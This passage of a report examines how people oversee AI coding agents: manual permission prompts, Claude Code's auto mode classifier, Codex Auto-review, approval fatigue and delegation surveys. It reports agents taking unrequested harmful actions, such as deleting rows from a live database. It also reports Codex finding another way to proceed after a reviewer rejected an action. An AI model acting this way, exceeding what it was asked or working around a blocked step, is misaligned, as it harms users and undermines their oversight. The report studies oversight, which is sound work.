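| Rules the participant set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

This was easier than Anthropic's test because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were ones to watch for. Those actions were also milder. When participants decided on every action, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals probably reflect what people wanted rather than a failure to notice.

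The second row shows a weakness in asking people to settle doubtful cases. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 percent of them. Auto mode instead blocks the action, and the agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, auto mode reverts to manual approval.

*Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of developers' self-reported habits, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people who work in software. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that, with three hours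 to deliver some work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Volunteers reported these figures about themselves, so the real ones are probably less flattering. They still suggest that people are selective about what they check closely, since 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn agent developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry.

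Even people who read permission prompts carefully may not learn much from them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, users must decide whether to allow an action without any context, and in the other, they see the raw command, which most people without technical training cannot judge. Experts can also have trouble judging a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

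The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. Because every report describes a failure, the numbers don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

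But users chose the mode themselves, and they may choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto switches it off and verifies each action by hand when a session touches production systems, including through Terraform, the tool that deleted Grigorev's database. Anthropic advises its users to do the same.

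This habit alone could produce the gap. Suppose both modes are equally safe, and serious harm occurs in 10 percent of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1 percent of the others. If 59 percent of the manual sessions and 16 percent of the auto mode sessions touched production systems, their harm rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. These shares are invented, and the true difference between the two groups may be much smaller. A fair test would assign real sessions to the two modes at random.

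The comparison shows that manual approval often fails to prevent serious harm, but not how many of the same sessions would have gone wrong in auto mode.

### Similar figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that typically covers only the current project. It also has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex needs approval to act outside these limits. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second AI agent decide whether to give that approval, through a feature called Auto-review.

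*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, Codex found another way to proceed in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 approval requests.

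Auto-review therefore approves about 99 percent of the actions it reviews, more than Claude Code users do, and boredom can't explain its rate. The two products request approval for different actions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but Auto-review's high rate is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 97 percent.

By April, OpenAI's staff used Auto-review for most of their work in the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizeable minority of internal users had written a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. By June, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were just as broad.

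OpenAI has also reported that more than 70 percent of users in May 2026 asked Codex to do something that would take a person over an hour. This figure measures how much work people hand over, but not how closely they supervise the agent. As The Next Web points out, every statistic in OpenAI's research on Codex use comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in the results.

Evidence from outside these companies is scarcer. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues on code that developers submitted to shared projects. Contributions written partly by AI got fewer recorded reviews and comments than those written by people alone, and project members accepted them faster. This is consistent with lighter checking, although the AI contributions may also have been simpler.

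### When a setting makes the first move

Before August, Claude Code users who wanted fewer permission prompts had to turn them off themselves. By June, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it also stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the computing the classifier uses. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached their staff.

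When a user keeps the new default, Anthropic has made the trustor's decision for her. Anthropic also sells the agent and supplies the classifier. The user can switch modes with a keystroke, but only if she knows other modes exist.

The new default gives more autonomy to the agents of people who used to approve each action, but people who had turned off all checks gain a reviewer if they accept the change. Auto mode also sets aside rules that allow every Python command. People who had already chosen another default may get a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch, and those whose organisation has fixed the setting see no difference. The most permissive users could therefore end up safer, while careful users lose some protection unless they opt out.

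The change also makes usage data harder to interpret. The rise from 20 to 40 percent in the February study reflected users' choices, because they had to turn approvals off themselves. Now a session may run uninterrupted only because the user kept the default settings. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, but much of that increase must come from removing the prompts, regardless of how much users trust the agent.

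When people leave auto mode is now more informative than when they use it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding but approves each comment Claude writes on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kunsman says he weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and how catastrophic that would be, which is an informal description of the delegation threshold. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so the exceptions they make are better evidence than their enthusiasm.

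### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want to give agents less autonomy than these developers do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked each respondent to consider nine tasks and say how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15.0 percent of cases and "none" in 16.0 percent, with the rest in between. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and most reluctant about mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 percent wanted no automation.

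They also trusted an AI agent working alone (3.02 on a five-point scale) less than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43). The paper cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which most US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but that question is so general that it is weak evidence about permission settings.

People may also want control less strongly than such results suggest. Only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, although respondents who wanted no automation did not get this question.

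The survey and usage data differ partly because only the survey includes people who would never use an agent for the task. Developers can also test code and often undo a bad change, which is harder with medical advice. Survey respondents were bolder about communication, the task they most often wanted fully automated (25.3 percent), while Zhou and Magnussen make an exception for messages to other people. Perhaps the survey's tasks seemed more routine, or perhaps people become more cautious once an agent can write to their colleagues.

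Survey respondents can also say they want the final say without having to answer the prompts that follow. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, the third group first stated what they wanted and then had to deal with the consequences. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". When the agent then asked about actions that nobody had requested, they approved 67 percent of them.

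Participants who set no rules and decided on every action approved only 40 percent. Part of the difference arises because "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions people objected to most. But even counting the blocked actions as refusals, 60 percent of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, although Yan recruited some of this group separately, so they may have been more permissive from the start.

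People can consistently want to be asked about an action and then approve it. Someone may want to know before an agent spends $12 on travel insurance and still be happy to buy it. Approval requests become a problem when the ones a user cares about are mixed with many she doesn't. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1 percent wanted finer control over what agents can access, and 57.9 percent wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. Both would let people set limits beforehand and review actions afterwards, without having to judge every command in between. If an agent asks about every file search, its user may have approved 50 other actions before it asks about the email she wanted to read. After that many approvals, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20.
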